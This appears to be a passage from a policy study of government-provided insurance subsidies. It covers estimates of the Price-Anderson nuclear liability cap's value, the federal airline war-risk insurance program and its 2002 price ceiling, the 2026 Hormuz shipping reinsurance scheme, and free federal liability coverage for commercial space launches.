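When nobody sells coverage above the cap, its price has to be estimated. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, started with the coverage that owners did buy. They used the premium for the first $160 million of damage to infer roughly what losses insurers expect from smaller accidents, and took the chance of the very worst accident from a government estimate. They then fitted a curve to both to estimate the odds of accidents in between.

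Horst's 2006 doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, sets out the numbers Dubin and Rothwell used. In 1984 the average owner paid $400,000 a year for coverage of off-site damage between $1 million and $160 million. Insurers refunded 70 percent of the premium after ten years without losses, and Dubin and Rothwell took that share, $280,000, as the insurers' expected yearly payout. For the worst case they used a 1985 assessment in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of an accident causing $10 billion of property damage at 0.8 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

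They assumed that losses follow a log-logistic distribution, in which the yearly chance of a loss greater than L million dollars is

P(loss > L) = 1 / (1 + e^(a + b ln L))

Here a sets how common accidents are, and b sets how quickly they become rarer as the damage grows. The two facts are enough to determine both numbers, so only one curve fits. The value of the cap is the average yearly loss above the cap, up to the $10 billion worst case. This is the break-even benchmark, since it adds no risk charge. Dubin and Rothwell estimated this value at $60 million per reactor-year before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 amendments.

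The federal Energy Information Administration relied on their result in 1992 to value the whole industry's subsidy at $3.05 billion a year, according to *Is the Price-Anderson Act a Subsidy?*, a fact sheet from the Safe Energy Communication Council, a coalition of groups critical of nuclear power. An economist also cited the $22 million figure in a Canadian court case over that country's own liability cap.

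### Three corrections to one estimate

Eight years later, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The mistake appears to have concerned what insurers owe after a very large accident. They pay the first $160 million of a $10 billion loss, just as they would pay all of a $160 million loss. An analyst who assumes that the policy covers only accidents smaller than $160 million will attribute the whole premium to those accidents and overestimate the damage insurers expect. Correcting the contract terms reduced the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million per reactor-year before 1988 and $2.3 million afterward.

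Horst then found a mathematical mistake in both papers. Averaging the losses requires the density of the distribution, which is the slope of the curve, and both papers had left out a factor of b/L. Restoring it cut the estimated subsidy to about $33,000 before 1988 and $3,000 afterward. With Horst's values of a and b, the expected loss between $560 million and $10 billion does come to $33,000. On the same curve, the insurers' share of accidents above $160 million accounts for only about $22,000 of the $280,000 expected payout. If that was the misread term, misreading it would have made little difference with the correct formula.

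But $33,000 isn't believable either. The corrected curve implies a 6.8 percent chance per reactor-year of an accident that does more than $1 million of off-site damage, or about seven such accidents a year among a hundred reactors. The record is far better. The costliest American accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, and no American accident has exceeded the private layer.

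Horst therefore tried other versions. One set the chance of an accident at 0.057 percent a year, close to what an earlier analyst had inferred from insurers' rates, and treated the premium refunds separately. It gave $239,000 before 1988 and $3,000 afterward. The later figure is low largely because the assumed worst case, $10 billion, was only about $3 billion above the new cap. That worst case also excluded deaths and illness. When Horst raised it to $500 billion, an admittedly arbitrary number, the same model gave $5.1 million before 1988 and $3.2 million afterward.

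| Estimate | Before the 1988 amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million (0.75 cents) | $22 million (0.28 cents) |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million (0.17 cents) | $2.3 million (0.03 cents) |
| Horst, same model with the formula corrected | $33,000 (0.0004 cents) | $3,000 (0.00004 cents) |
| Horst, rarer accidents and a $500 billion worst case | $5.1 million (0.06 cents) | $3.2 million (0.04 cents) |

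The dollar figures are per reactor-year, and the cents are per kilowatt-hour for a reactor that produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

Correcting the mathematics does not fix the method's main weakness, which is that insurers don't know the true odds either. Heyes called this "symmetric ignorance" in *Regulation*. He did not think his own number was closer to the truth than the one it replaced, and said the real subsidy might well be ten times larger. Rothwell had also come to think the approach should be reexamined.

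The cap's value to a reactor owner depends heavily on the odds of a severe accident. Suppose an accident at one reactor did $100 billion of damage, which is $83.7 billion above today's cap. If the yearly chance of that accident were one in a million, the cap would reduce the owner's expected liability by about $84,000 a year. At one in 100,000, the reduction would be $837,000, and at one in 10,000, about $8.4 million. There is no way to tell which figure is right from the premium for the first $160 million of damage.

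### Cents that do not add up

The same *Regulation* article gives the 1998 estimate as perhaps 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Heyes's own guess as anything from 0.5 to 30 cents. These numbers look about a hundred times too high, most likely because of a misplaced decimal point. Spread over 8 billion kilowatt-hours, $2.3 million is 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 30 cents, the cap would be worth $2.4 billion a year to a single reactor, more than three times what its electricity would have sold for at 8.5 cents, the average American price in 2006. Dividing Heyes's range by 100 gives 0.005 to 0.3 cents, or $400,000 to $24 million per reactor-year, which fits the published estimates well.

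The error seems to have affected later work. Koplow of Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, adopted a range of 0.1 to 2.5 cents in *Nuclear Power: Still Not Viable without Subsidies* (2011), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The report cites Heyes for values between 0.5 and 2.5 cents, which match neither range in Heyes's article but are similarly inflated. The top of Koplow's range would be $200 million per reactor-year, nine times the uncorrected 1990 estimate. Even the bottom, at $8 million, is more than three times what Heyes and Liston-Heyes calculated.

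Koplow's range, the main one published since 2010, comes from older studies rather than a new calculation. Two of those studies contain much lower estimates than Heyes's article. The Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy below $600,000 per reactor-year in 2008, or less than 0.01 cents, though it gave few details of its method. Fiore's 2008 study of French reactors estimated at most 3.3 million euros. The General Accounting Office's 1975 estimate, based on the likely cost of extra insurance, comes to $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor in 2001 dollars.

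The evidence about how much an accident can cost has changed since 2010. The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. Because three reactors released radiation, a similar accident in the United States would count as three incidents, with a combined cap of $47.8 billion. About half the harm would go uncompensated unless Congress acted. Earth Track, which also counts cleanup, puts Japan's liabilities at more than 15 times the American pool. The $10 billion worst case that Dubin and Rothwell used now looks much too small, which would make their method understate the subsidy. Fukushima is weaker evidence about the odds of an accident at American plants, which differ in design and location.

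At a break-even premium, the liability limit is most likely worth between tens of thousands and several million dollars per reactor-year, a small part of the price of electricity. A private insurer would charge far more than break-even for such an uncertain risk. If it added the 400 to 600 percent markup typical of private disaster contracts in the 1990s, the $2.3 million estimate would rise to between $11.5 million and $16 million, or up to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

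### Whether the cap is a subsidy at all

The liability limit is worth something to reactor owners even if the government never pays a claim, just as free car insurance, in Heyes's example, is worth having even in a year without a crash. Some people in the industry deny that there is anything to measure. In *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a writer for the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights found it hard to call the Act a subsidy when the government had never paid a claim under it. That objection has been even weaker for large reactors since 1982, because they no longer have a federal layer of coverage and the government could pay nothing even after an accident that exceeded the cap.

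Price-Anderson subsidizes reactor owners because they don't have to buy the coverage they would otherwise need above the liability cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress in 1983 that "the subsidy is real." Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, disputed this before the Senate in 2002, saying that customers pay for Price-Anderson coverage through their electricity bills and that it is "not a federal subsidy." But customers pay only for the coverage that owners buy, which stops at the cap.

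The economist Benjamin Zycher has a more interesting objection. Heyes groups him with those who think the lack of payouts settles the matter, but Zycher's letter to Regulation (1992) draws on Ronald Coase's analysis of cases where one person's activity harms another. Zycher imagines a train whose sparks burn $100 worth of a farmer's corn and would cost $150 to suppress. If the two can bargain easily, the train will keep running whoever has the legal right, which determines only who pays whom. When bargaining is too difficult, as it is between a reactor's owner and everyone who lives nearby, the best rule is the one that minimizes the total cost of accidents and precautions. Some neighbors could avoid harm cheaply by living elsewhere, and a liability cap gives them more reason to do so because they can't expect full compensation. Zycher concludes that the cap allocates property rights efficiently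 and therefore isn't a subsidy.

The argument shows that unlimited liability isn't automatically the best rule, but Zycher agrees that the cap transfers wealth to reactor owners, whether or not that transfer is efficient. Zycher's later article for The Hill, *Is the Nuclear Liability Limit a Subsidy, or Not?* (2016), compares reactors to hurricane zones, where accurately priced insurance discourages people from building. But American property policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family near a reactor never sees a premium that reflects the danger. Zycher also concedes that the cap would serve no purpose if the government would compensate the victims anyway, which Congress might well do.

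Rothwell replied to the 1992 letter that the cap is a subsidy because it lowers the premiums that utilities would pay if full insurance were available. Ten years later, *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (Rothwell 2002) concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy" through the Act. The conclusions differ because the 1992 reply compared the cap with full insurance, while the 2002 paper compared it with what dangerous businesses normally do, which is to buy the insurance they can get and go bankrupt if the damage exceeds their assets. Many nuclear companies were then worth less than the total the Act made available, so victims could collect more under the Act than from a bankrupt owner.

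Horst makes this comparison exact for a plant whose safety spending regulators fix. Under the old $560 million cap, suppose a utility faces a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $10 billion accident and could pay $2 billion from its insurance and assets. Compared with full liability, the cap saves the utility the expected harm above $560 million, which is $94,400 a year. But if the utility could go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, the cap saves it only the expected harm between $560 million and $2 billion, which is $14,400 a year.

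The same utility would run out of money long before damages reached today's cap of $16.3 billion. The Act may therefore increase what reactor owners as a group have to pay after an accident. The utility that caused the accident would still benefit, because it owes only its insurance and about $166 million for each reactor it owns, and other owners pay most of the rest.

Bankruptcy is the right comparison if, without the cap, Congress would let a company with $2 billion run a reactor that could do $100 billion of damage. If regulators would instead insist on full coverage, much as states require drivers to carry insurance, full liability is the closer comparison. Either way, the cap can't be worth more to an owner than the profit the plant makes with it, although the expected harm to the public can exceed that profit. Horst points out that an owner facing a ruinous insurance bill could close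 the plant instead.

Heyes and Koplow both ask why the industry has fought for the cap for decades if it is worth so little. Vice President Dick Cheney said that without it nobody would invest in nuclear plants, and the industry still calls it a prerequisite for new ones. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, called for repealing the cap, which owners plainly value at more than 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour.

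The cap may be valuable partly because investors care about the worst case as well as the average. Koplow suggests that it helps owners mainly by persuading lenders to accept a lower return. Without the cap, an owner might also have to buy insurance at a price nobody knows. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that the average site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million in 2025 for its $500 million of private coverage. At that rate, insuring the $83.7 billion between today's cap and a $100 billion accident would cost $184 million a year, or 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is probably too high, because higher layers normally cost less per dollar of coverage. But insurers might not sell that much coverage at any price, so an owner who had to find it would have good reason to prefer the cap.

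## Airline war-risk insurance after 2001: a price ceiling written into law

Airline war-risk insurance is easier to price than coverage above the nuclear liability cap because private insurers sold it before September 11, 2001, withdrew much of it afterward and later returned. The federal government filled the gap for 13 years, and for most of that time a law limited its premiums regardless of the risk.

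War-risk insurance covers losses from war, terrorism, hijacking and sabotage, which ordinary aviation policies exclude. It pays for damage to the aircraft (the hull), harm to passengers and crew, and third-party claims from people and property owners on the ground. Few airlines can fly without it, because their lenders and the companies that lease them aircraft usually require it.

### Fifty years as a defense program

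Congress created the federal program in 1951 with the Korean War airlift in mind. The law let the Secretary of Commerce set premiums after looking at private rates, and the premiums went into a revolving fund that paid the claims. The FAA took over the program in 1966. By the 1990s, nearly all of its policies were free coverage for military charters. The agency sold coverage only when the president found that flights to a particular place abroad served American foreign policy.

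The president made such a finding during the Gulf War. In January 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service, the private price of covering one flight to or from Israel rose from $6,000 to $125,000. Trans World Airlines and Pan Am stopped flying there, while Tower Air, a small carrier, kept up two departures a week from Israel with federal insurance. Once Iraqi missiles began landing in Israel, the FAA, which could still decline risks at the time, reportedly refused to insure Tower's flights into Tel Aviv. It continued to cover the flights out, on planes that had just carried American troops and supplies to Saudi Arabia.

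GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2003) reported four claims since the program began, the largest for only $122,469. But a single serious loss could have emptied the fund. In *Aviation Insurance* (1994), GAO asked Congress to give the program a way to pay large claims on time. Congress largely did so for flights sponsored by the Defense Department, but left gaps for other flights.

### What Congress did in September 2001

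Private war-risk policies let the insurer cancel on seven days' notice. After the attacks, insurers canceled airlines' third-party coverage worldwide, then offered some of it back with lower limits and new surcharges of $1.25 per boarding passenger and 5 cents per $100 of fleet value. GAO estimated that the yearly war-risk bill for the 14 largest American carriers rose from about $12 million to about $719 million. The increase was partly due to the low starting price, since insurers had previously charged separately only for the hull and covered war-risk liability at no extra cost.

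On September 22, President Bush signed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in cash compensation and authorized the government to repay increases in their war-risk premiums over the rates of September 4 to 10. Congress provided no new money for the repayments, so the FAA paid from the revolving fund and could afford only 30 days. It repaid $68 million to 183 carriers, including $58 million to the 14 largest. Thirty days of a $707 million yearly increase comes to $58 million, so the government covered essentially all of the increase for that month.

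The law also let the FAA insure domestic flights for the first time. The Secretary of Transportation found that private third-party coverage was no longer available on reasonable terms, and the FAA began selling its own. By February 2003 it had extended up to $113 billion of coverage to 71 carriers. The revolving fund for paying claims then held about $194 million, while a single carrier's claim could range from $500 million to $4 billion.

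A less familiar provision of the 2001 law, in the U.S. Code's *Aviation Insurance* chapter, may have been worth much more. If the Secretary certified that an airline was the victim of a terrorist act, the airline owed third parties no more than $100 million in total. The government was responsible for the excess, which the nuclear cap leaves with victims. The text sets no upper limit on the government's share and no premium for it. Airlines couldn't count on the protection because the Secretary decided case by case after an attack, which is presumably why they kept buying third-party insurance. Congress enacted the provision for 180 days, then renewed it until December 2014.

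### The 2002 ceiling

The Homeland Security Act, which became law on November 25, 2002, set the price limit. Its Title XII, *Airline War Risk Insurance Legislation*, required the government to extend the third-party policies it had already issued and to add coverage for hulls, passengers and crew. The additional premium had to be "comparable" to the third-party premium, and the total could not be more than twice what the airline was paying the government for its third-party policy on June 19, 2002.

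Suppose an airline paid $2 million a year for third-party coverage on that date. From then on, the FAA could charge it at most $4 million for third-party, hull and passenger coverage together. The limit would stay at $4 million even if intelligence agencies learned of a new plot against airliners, or better data showed that the original premium was far too low. Another section of the same chapter requires the Secretary to base premiums on risk "to the extent practical," but the ceiling took precedence wherever the two conflicted. The FAA told the Congressional Research Service that the ceiling had affected most of the premiums it collected, and that past premiums had not covered the full risk.

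Congress froze a price that the government itself had set during the crisis. The benchmark was the federal premium in June 2002, nine months after the attacks, so the wording of the act doesn't support the Congressional Research Service's own summary, which describes the federal premiums as based on what coverage cost before the attacks. Airlines ended up paying the government around $150 million a year, compared with the $12 million that the largest of them had paid private insurers before September 11.

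Title XII also ordered the Secretary to report within 90 days on the availability and cost of private war-risk insurance. Congress therefore fixed the price before receiving the report that might have helped determine it.

The act also benefited airlines by requiring coverage to begin with the first dollar of loss. By contrast, nuclear plant owners in 1957 had to buy $60 million of private insurance before federal coverage began, and the wider terrorism insurance program of 2002 charges no premium but requires private insurers to pay a substantial deductible. The FAA policy defined war risk broadly enough to include vandalism and labor disturbances.

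The program's largest claim came from an incident in July 2012, when a SkyWest employee who was wanted in connection with a homicide took an unattended aircraft at night, taxied it through the airport fence, hit the terminal and several parked cars, and then killed himself. The FAA at first thought this was not a war risk, but government lawyers concluded that the policy covered any unauthorized control of an aircraft, and the fund paid $9.6 million. The only other claims after the 2001 attacks were for an attempted bombing in 2009 and apparent gunfire damage over Afghanistan, and together they came to less than half a million dollars.

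### What the premiums could pay for

In fiscal year 2013 the program collected about $163 million from 44 carriers. Coverage for each event averaged about $1.55 billion per carrier and totaled $68 billion, so the government was charging $2.40 per $1,000 of coverage. That is about fifty times the rate the nuclear program originally charged for the Dresden reactor, although the airline policies also covered small losses, which are more common.

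The September 11 attacks caused an estimated $5.6 billion of aircraft and liability losses, adjusted for inflation. At $163 million a year, premiums would just cover one attack on that scale every 34 years, if there were no other losses. Leaving interest out of this calculation makes little difference, because the fund's Treasury securities earned only about 1.3 percent in 2013, roughly the rate of inflation.

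By July 2014 the fund held about $2.2 billion, enough to pay one average airline's full claim but only 39 percent of the losses from another September 11. The Treasury would have had to cover the remaining $3.4 billion.

AviationPros' *Airline Federal Insurance Discounts May End* (2006) reported that about 70 airlines were paying the government a total of $150 million a year for war-risk insurance, and that experts thought private coverage would cost them at least $500 million.

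| Price | Yearly amount | Years of premiums needed to pay for $5.6 billion of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Private, 14 largest carriers, before the attacks | $12 million | about 470 |
| Private, 14 largest carriers, just after the attacks | $719 million | 8 |
| Federal, about 70 carriers, 2006 | $150 million | 37 |
| Private, same carriers, 2006 estimate | at least $500 million | 11 or fewer |
| Federal, 44 carriers, 2013 | $163 million | 34 |

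The subsidy in 2006 was therefore at least $350 million a year, measured against the private market price. The $500 million estimate is open to doubt because AviationPros did not name the experts behind it and it appeared while airlines were lobbying to renew the program. But insurers had quoted considerably more in 2001 for less coverage.

The comparison with the break-even premium is much harder because it depends on how often such attacks happen. Many experts date modern international terrorism from the hijacking of an Israeli airliner in 1968. Between then and 2014, there was one attack on the scale of September 11. One event in 46 years gives a 95 percent confidence range for the average frequency of once in about 8 years to once in about 1,800 years. Even this range assumes that the odds stayed constant, although airport security changed after 2001.

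Insurers' usual markups provide another rough check. Private disaster contracts in the 1990s were priced at five to seven times the expected loss. If the $500 million estimate included a similar markup, insurers expected to pay out $70 million to $100 million a year on average. The federal premium of $150 million would have covered that and left something for a risk charge. But war-risk insurers may have used quite different markups.

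Government estimates suggest the opposite. In March 2014 the Secretary of Transportation told Congress that extending the program would cost the budget more than $1 billion over ten years. If that figure was net of premiums, the Department of Transportation expected claims of at least $260 million a year, equivalent to losses on the scale of September 11 about every 21 years. The federal price was well below the private price in 2006, but it isn't clear whether it was below the average cost of the claims.

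The program's profits did not show that its premiums were high enough, though some supporters thought they did. A catastrophe insurer makes money at any price until a catastrophe happens. Wayne Wignes, who ran the aviation group at the insurance broker Aon, told PropertyCasualty360 in 2006 that the program had been "fabulously profitable" because there had been no claims. The government had made more than $100 million by then, but one average claim would have cost fifteen times that much.

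### Why the airlines left in 2014

In January 2014 the program covered airlines that carried 99 percent of American passenger traffic, measured in miles flown by paying passengers. Between April and August, 17 carriers canceled their policies. One had gone out of business, and the rest switched to private insurers. The 27 that remained carried about 4 percent of the traffic. The FAA cut its estimate of premiums for the next fiscal year to $18 million.

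The government's risk fell proportionally less than passenger traffic did. The remaining carriers still had $31 billion of combined coverage, 46 percent of the January total, because a small airline can do a great deal of damage on the ground with one plane.

Airlines left the federal program mainly because private insurers had more capacity and lower prices than before. The federal premium had hardly changed, with the total rising 9 percent between 2006 and 2013, less than consumer prices did. In 2006 the federal price was less than a third of the private one, but by the summer of 2014 it was no longer a bargain for most airlines. They left even though Malaysia Airlines had lost one aircraft in March and had another shot down over Ukraine in July, and some insurers were predicting that war-risk premiums could triple.

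This is fairly good evidence that the subsidy had disappeared for the risks private insurers would cover. But the program's authority was due to expire on September 30, so an airline that doubted Congress would renew it had reason to buy a private policy early, even at a slightly higher price. Terrorism losses on the new policies might also qualify for free federal reinsurance under the 2002 terrorism program, so the private price may have been partly subsidized too.

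The private policies also covered less. They excluded third-party claims from nuclear weapons, ended automatically if war broke out between any of the five major powers, and let the insurer cancel on a week's notice. The FAA policy expressly covered both nuclear detonations and great-power wars. The federal price for those losses was almost certainly still low, because private insurers would not sell the third-party coverage at all. The airlines gave up the federal coverage anyway, probably because it was worth little to an airline that would have no business left after a nuclear war.

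Congress had moved the program's expiration date more than two dozen times since 2002, sometimes by only a few weeks. On December 16, 2014, it ended the government's authority to sell war-risk coverage to airlines by changing the date to December 11, which had already passed.

### Rescue, defense or industrial policy

The law's stated purposes allow almost any reading. Before the attacks, the president could approve coverage only to carry out foreign policy. The 2001 law added "the interest of air commerce or national security," and presidents cited all three grounds when they renewed the program. Coverage was still conditional on private insurance being unavailable on reasonable terms, but the 2002 act required the Secretary to extend existing policies, which left little discretion to decide that the private market had recovered.

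The government's actions in the first months look like a rescue. Insurers had withdrawn on a week's notice, lenders would not let planes fly uninsured, and the government repaid 30 days of premiums as a stopgap. National defense explains little of what came after, because the free coverage for military charters ran under separate terms and would have continued without the cheap policies for domestic flights.

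By 2006 the case for a rescue had weakened. Southwest and Continental doubled their profits in the second quarter despite high fuel prices, and American was also profitable. Robert Hartwig, chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, said insurers were willing to take back some of the risk. Wignes, however, said that coverage for domestic carriers was still "effectively unavailable" and that two more crashes on September 11 could have bankrupted the insurers involved. Both represented clients or members, and they may have been talking about different amounts of coverage, since Hartwig doubted that insurers would take all of the risk.

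The Obama administration tried repeatedly to shrink the program. Its 2012 and 2013 budgets proposed a $150 million deductible. Applied to each event, that deductible would have eliminated every payment the program made after September 11, because the largest claim the fund ever paid was $9.6 million. The 2014 budget instead proposed that private insurers take over another 20 percent of the market each year, until the government's share fell to 20 percent in 2018. In March 2014 the administration asked Congress to limit the program to military coverage, permanent coverage for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and a 90-day emergency policy in case many private insurers canceled coverage at once.

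The airlines opposed these changes. Nicholas Calio, who led the trade group Airlines for America, said in 2013 that ending the program "undermines the economic viability of the U.S. airline industry" and could cost carriers hundreds of millions of dollars. The group asked for three more years on the same terms. A year later, private insurers covered most of the traffic flown by the program's customers, which suggests the warning was too strong, although a softer insurance market had helped.

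The record fits a rescue that became ordinary protection for an established industry. Nobody argued that airlines were an infant industry, and supporters justified the low price by pointing to airlines' costs and ticket prices rather than competition with foreign carriers. The clearest sign of industrial policy is a 2003 amendment that let the government insure aircraft manufacturers against terrorism losses above $50 million or the amount of private insurance they could get, whichever was greater. Only companies with majority American ownership and control qualified, which included Boeing and excluded its European rival, Airbus.

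### The European complaint

European governments insured their airlines after the attacks but ended that coverage in the fall of 2002, just as Congress was broadening the American coverage. From April 2005, a European Union regulation required every airline flying to, from or within the EU to carry insurance against war and terrorism. For the largest aircraft, the minimum third-party coverage was about $1.06 billion at 2014 exchange rates. European carriers had to buy this from private insurers, while American carriers on the same routes could buy it from the FAA at a capped premium.

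The EU saw the American program as an implied subsidy and an unfair advantage. According to Wignes, members of Congress answered that only American carriers had faced this risk. This may help explain why American coverage cost more after the attacks, but if the price is meant to reflect the risk, it is a reason to charge American airlines more. It justifies the subsidy only if the goal is to spare airlines the cost of being a target.

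The American carriers' advantage was too small to decide which airline won a transatlantic passenger. They flew roughly 740 million passengers in 2006, so a saving of $350 million comes to less than 50 cents each. A 2012 study for the European Commission, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that the world's airlines paid about $2.3 billion for basic insurance in 2011, or 80 cents per passenger. It also found that private insurers readily covered terrorism losses to passengers and hulls but still limited coverage for damage on the ground. European airlines had flown with that limited coverage for a decade, which is the best evidence that American airlines could have done so too.

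### The Iran war of 2026

The 2014 proposal for emergency coverage became law. Under the law, in effect since December 2022, the government can insure an airline for up to 90 days if its private insurer cancels its war-risk liability coverage. The premium is a prorated share of what the airline was paying under the canceled policy, even if flying has become more dangerous. An airline that had been paying $4 million a year would owe about $990,000 for 90 days.

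Congress thus fixed the program's duration but again tied its price to past premiums. Insurers cancel when they think the risk has jumped, which is when the old premium is most out of date. In the Gulf War example, a federal policy at the old rate would have cost $6,000 a flight when the market price was $125,000. Unlike in 2001, however, an airline gets no help under the 2022 law if its insurer raises the price without canceling.

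The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, seems mostly to have made aviation insurance more expensive. *Impacts of war in Iran on the insurance sector*, from Kennedys, a law firm that advises insurers, reported increases of 10 percent or more for lower-risk airlines and much larger ones for airlines on Middle East routes. *Iran conflict reshapes airline insurance pricing into 2026* (Araullo, 2026) reported a warning from the broker WTW that insurers' capacity was tightening. The FAA has not reopened its ordinary premium program and describes war-risk insurance as available from commercial insurers. It still offers free coverage to airlines working for the Defense Department, under authority that runs until September 2028.

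The government promised far more coverage for ships. Iran's attacks and threats nearly stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried more than a quarter of the world's seaborne crude oil and petroleum trade. On March 3, President Trump ordered the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that normally finances and insures private investment abroad, to cover all trade through the Gulf "at a very reasonable price." Three days later the agency pledged $20 billion of reinsurance, which private partners would match. The Congressional Research Service's *DFC Shipping Reinsurance Facility* (2026) noted that a very reasonable price for shippers might conflict with the agency's legal duty to minimize the cost to taxpayers.

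The maritime lawyer Jon Werner told Dyson, Jacobs and Ross (2026) that if the agency offered coverage at prewar rates, it would effectively set a cap that private insurers would have to acknowledge. That cap would have resembled the airline ceiling, except that competition rather than statute would have imposed it.

The final design made underpricing less likely. Chubb (2026), the insurer that agreed to lead the scheme, announced that it would set the prices and terms, put its own money at risk and handle the claims, while the government would decide which ships were eligible. An insurer that shares the losses has a reason to resist prices that are too low. The Bureau of the Budget had wanted a similar arrangement for nuclear power in 1956. Still, the government could have undercharged for its own half of the coverage, and no price for that half became public.

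The scheme's prices went untested in its first months. Sellers reported in May that no ship had used it (*Washington's $40 billion Hormuz insurance fix*). Coverage applied only to ships under naval escort, and Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, told investors in April that the planned convoys had "yet to occur" (gCaptain, *Chubb Says U.S. Hormuz Insurance Backstop Stalled as Military Convoys Fail*). The navy escorted two vessels in early May during a short-lived effort, but a Chubb spokesperson told Insurance Business that there had been no escort of the kind the program required (*Washington misread Hormuz*).

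Private insurers kept selling war-risk coverage for the Strait of Hormuz throughout, at high prices. In June, after Iran and the United States signed a preliminary peace agreement, Chubb joined insurers at Lloyd's of London in a new private consortium. *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain* (Lin, 2026) found coverage readily available but premiums still well above prewar levels. By September, marine insurers had losses of about $2 billion, according to *Marine insurers count $2bn bill as Rotterdam gathering weighs market* (Sellers, 2026). Many shipowners had stayed away because they feared for their crews and vessels, and cheaper insurance would not have changed that.

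Cheap coverage for the strait would also have been poorly targeted as industrial policy, because ships of many countries use Hormuz, whereas the airline program was built around American carriers. Shaheen (2026), a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, asked the agency in March whether the plan would benefit the United States or adversaries such as China. The agency's governing law bars it from supporting projects in China, and the Congressional Research Service warned that some of the ships or cargoes the agency was offering to insure might have Chinese owners or be bound for Chinese ports.

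## Space launches: free federal coverage to match foreign rivals

Since 1988, the United States government has offered free coverage for commercial space launches. Foreign competition was a central argument for this, though it had little effect on what the government charged for nuclear or airline coverage. According to GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act Amendments of 1988 to help American launch companies compete while keeping the cost to taxpayers low.

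### Three layers

A rocket that goes off course can kill people who have nothing to do with the launch. The 1988 law divides the resulting claims into three layers.

The launch company is responsible for the first layer of losses. The FAA, which licenses launches, calculates a "maximum probable loss", the largest loss to outsiders that it considers reasonably likely. The company must insure itself for that amount or show that it could pay. The law caps the required coverage for outsiders' claims at $500 million, or at the most that insurers will sell at a reasonable cost if that is less. The company also needs separate coverage of up to $100 million for damage to government property.

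The government may pay claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. GAO put that limit at $2.7 billion in 2012 and $3.1 billion in 2017, and inflation since then brings it to about $4 billion. The government charges no premium for this coverage. The company is liable for claims above the limit but doesn't have to insure against them. Launch companies therefore have no liability cap like the one that protects reactor owners, though an award of several billion dollars would bankrupt most launch companies.

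The free layer also protects the company's customers and suppliers. It comes with the license, so a foreign company that launches from American soil gets it too.

The government can pay the claims it promised to cover only if Congress has provided the money or approved the payment, according to the summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. Until then, GAO explains, the government has no legal liability and the promise does not appear in the budget. Some insurers told GAO that they expected the government to pay anyway.

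The United States would owe compensation for damage abroad even without the 1988 law, because two space treaties, from 1967 and 1972, make a country liable for the harm that objects it launches do to other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) lists these obligations among the motives for the law. The insurance requirement moved the first part of that risk from the Treasury to private insurers.

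The free layer of federal coverage was due to expire at the end of 2012. The FAA wanted five more years and the industry wanted permanent authority, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Wants FAA To Update Method for Calculating Liability Insurance Requirements*. Congress instead kept renewing it for limited periods. A 2015 law extended it to September 2025. The fiscal 2025 defense authorization then extended it to September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

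### Unlimited coverage abroad

In 2012 supporters of renewal pointed to what other governments offered. China was reported to cover all claims above $100 million, France all claims above 60 million euros (about $75 million), and Russia all claims above $80 million or $300 million, depending on the rocket. None of them set an upper limit, while the American limit was $2.7 billion.

Launch companies and their customers told GAO they thought that if the American coverage ended, the companies would buy more insurance and raise their prices. They said suppliers might also charge more, because a victim could sue the maker of a faulty engine. Satellite owners could be sued too if their payload helped cause a crash, which would give them a reason to launch from a country whose government would pay the claims. The companies and their customers expected that with fewer American launches, each would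 have to bear more of the cost of keeping rocket factories open, and the American government, a major customer, would pay more for its own launches.

American companies were already losing to foreign rivals. From 2002 to 2011, Russia conducted 43 percent of the world's commercial launches and France's launch company conducted 24 percent. American companies conducted 17 percent over the same period, with none in 2011.

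GAO concluded that the effect of ending the coverage was unknown. Several customers said they might be more likely to choose foreign launch companies without it, but, like the reactor builders of the 1950s, they stood to gain from saying so. They cared most about price and reliability, and American launches were much more expensive. Two customers said a launch that cost about $120 million from an American company might cost $80 million to $100 million from a French one and $40 million to $60 million from a Chinese one.

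Insurance was a small part of that gap. Premiums were about 1 percent of the coverage a company bought. The FAA required an average of $99 million in coverage per launch, so the typical premium was about $1 million. Insurers were generally willing to sell up to $500 million in coverage. At the same rate, the additional $400 million would have cost about $4 million, for a launch that was already $20 million to $80 million more expensive than its rivals.

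The foreign promises were also untested, because no commercial launch anywhere had produced a claim large enough to reach a government's layer of coverage. Nobody knew whether China, France, Russia or the United States would pay. GAO took the foreign terms from studies published in 2002 and 2006, and left out India because its sources conflicted. The difference between a limited and an unlimited promise mattered only if an accident caused more than about $2.8 billion of damage. For smaller accidents, the relevant figure was the amount at which government coverage began, and the American average of $99 million was well within the foreign range.

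### What the free layer was worth

The value of the free coverage depends heavily on the benchmark. The FAA tries to set the required insurance so that the chance of a loss exceeding it is below 1 in 10 million per launch. If it succeeds, the government's expected payout is less than $270 per launch, even if every such loss uses up the full $2.7 billion of coverage.

| Basis for the charge, 2012 | Cost per launch |
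|---|---|
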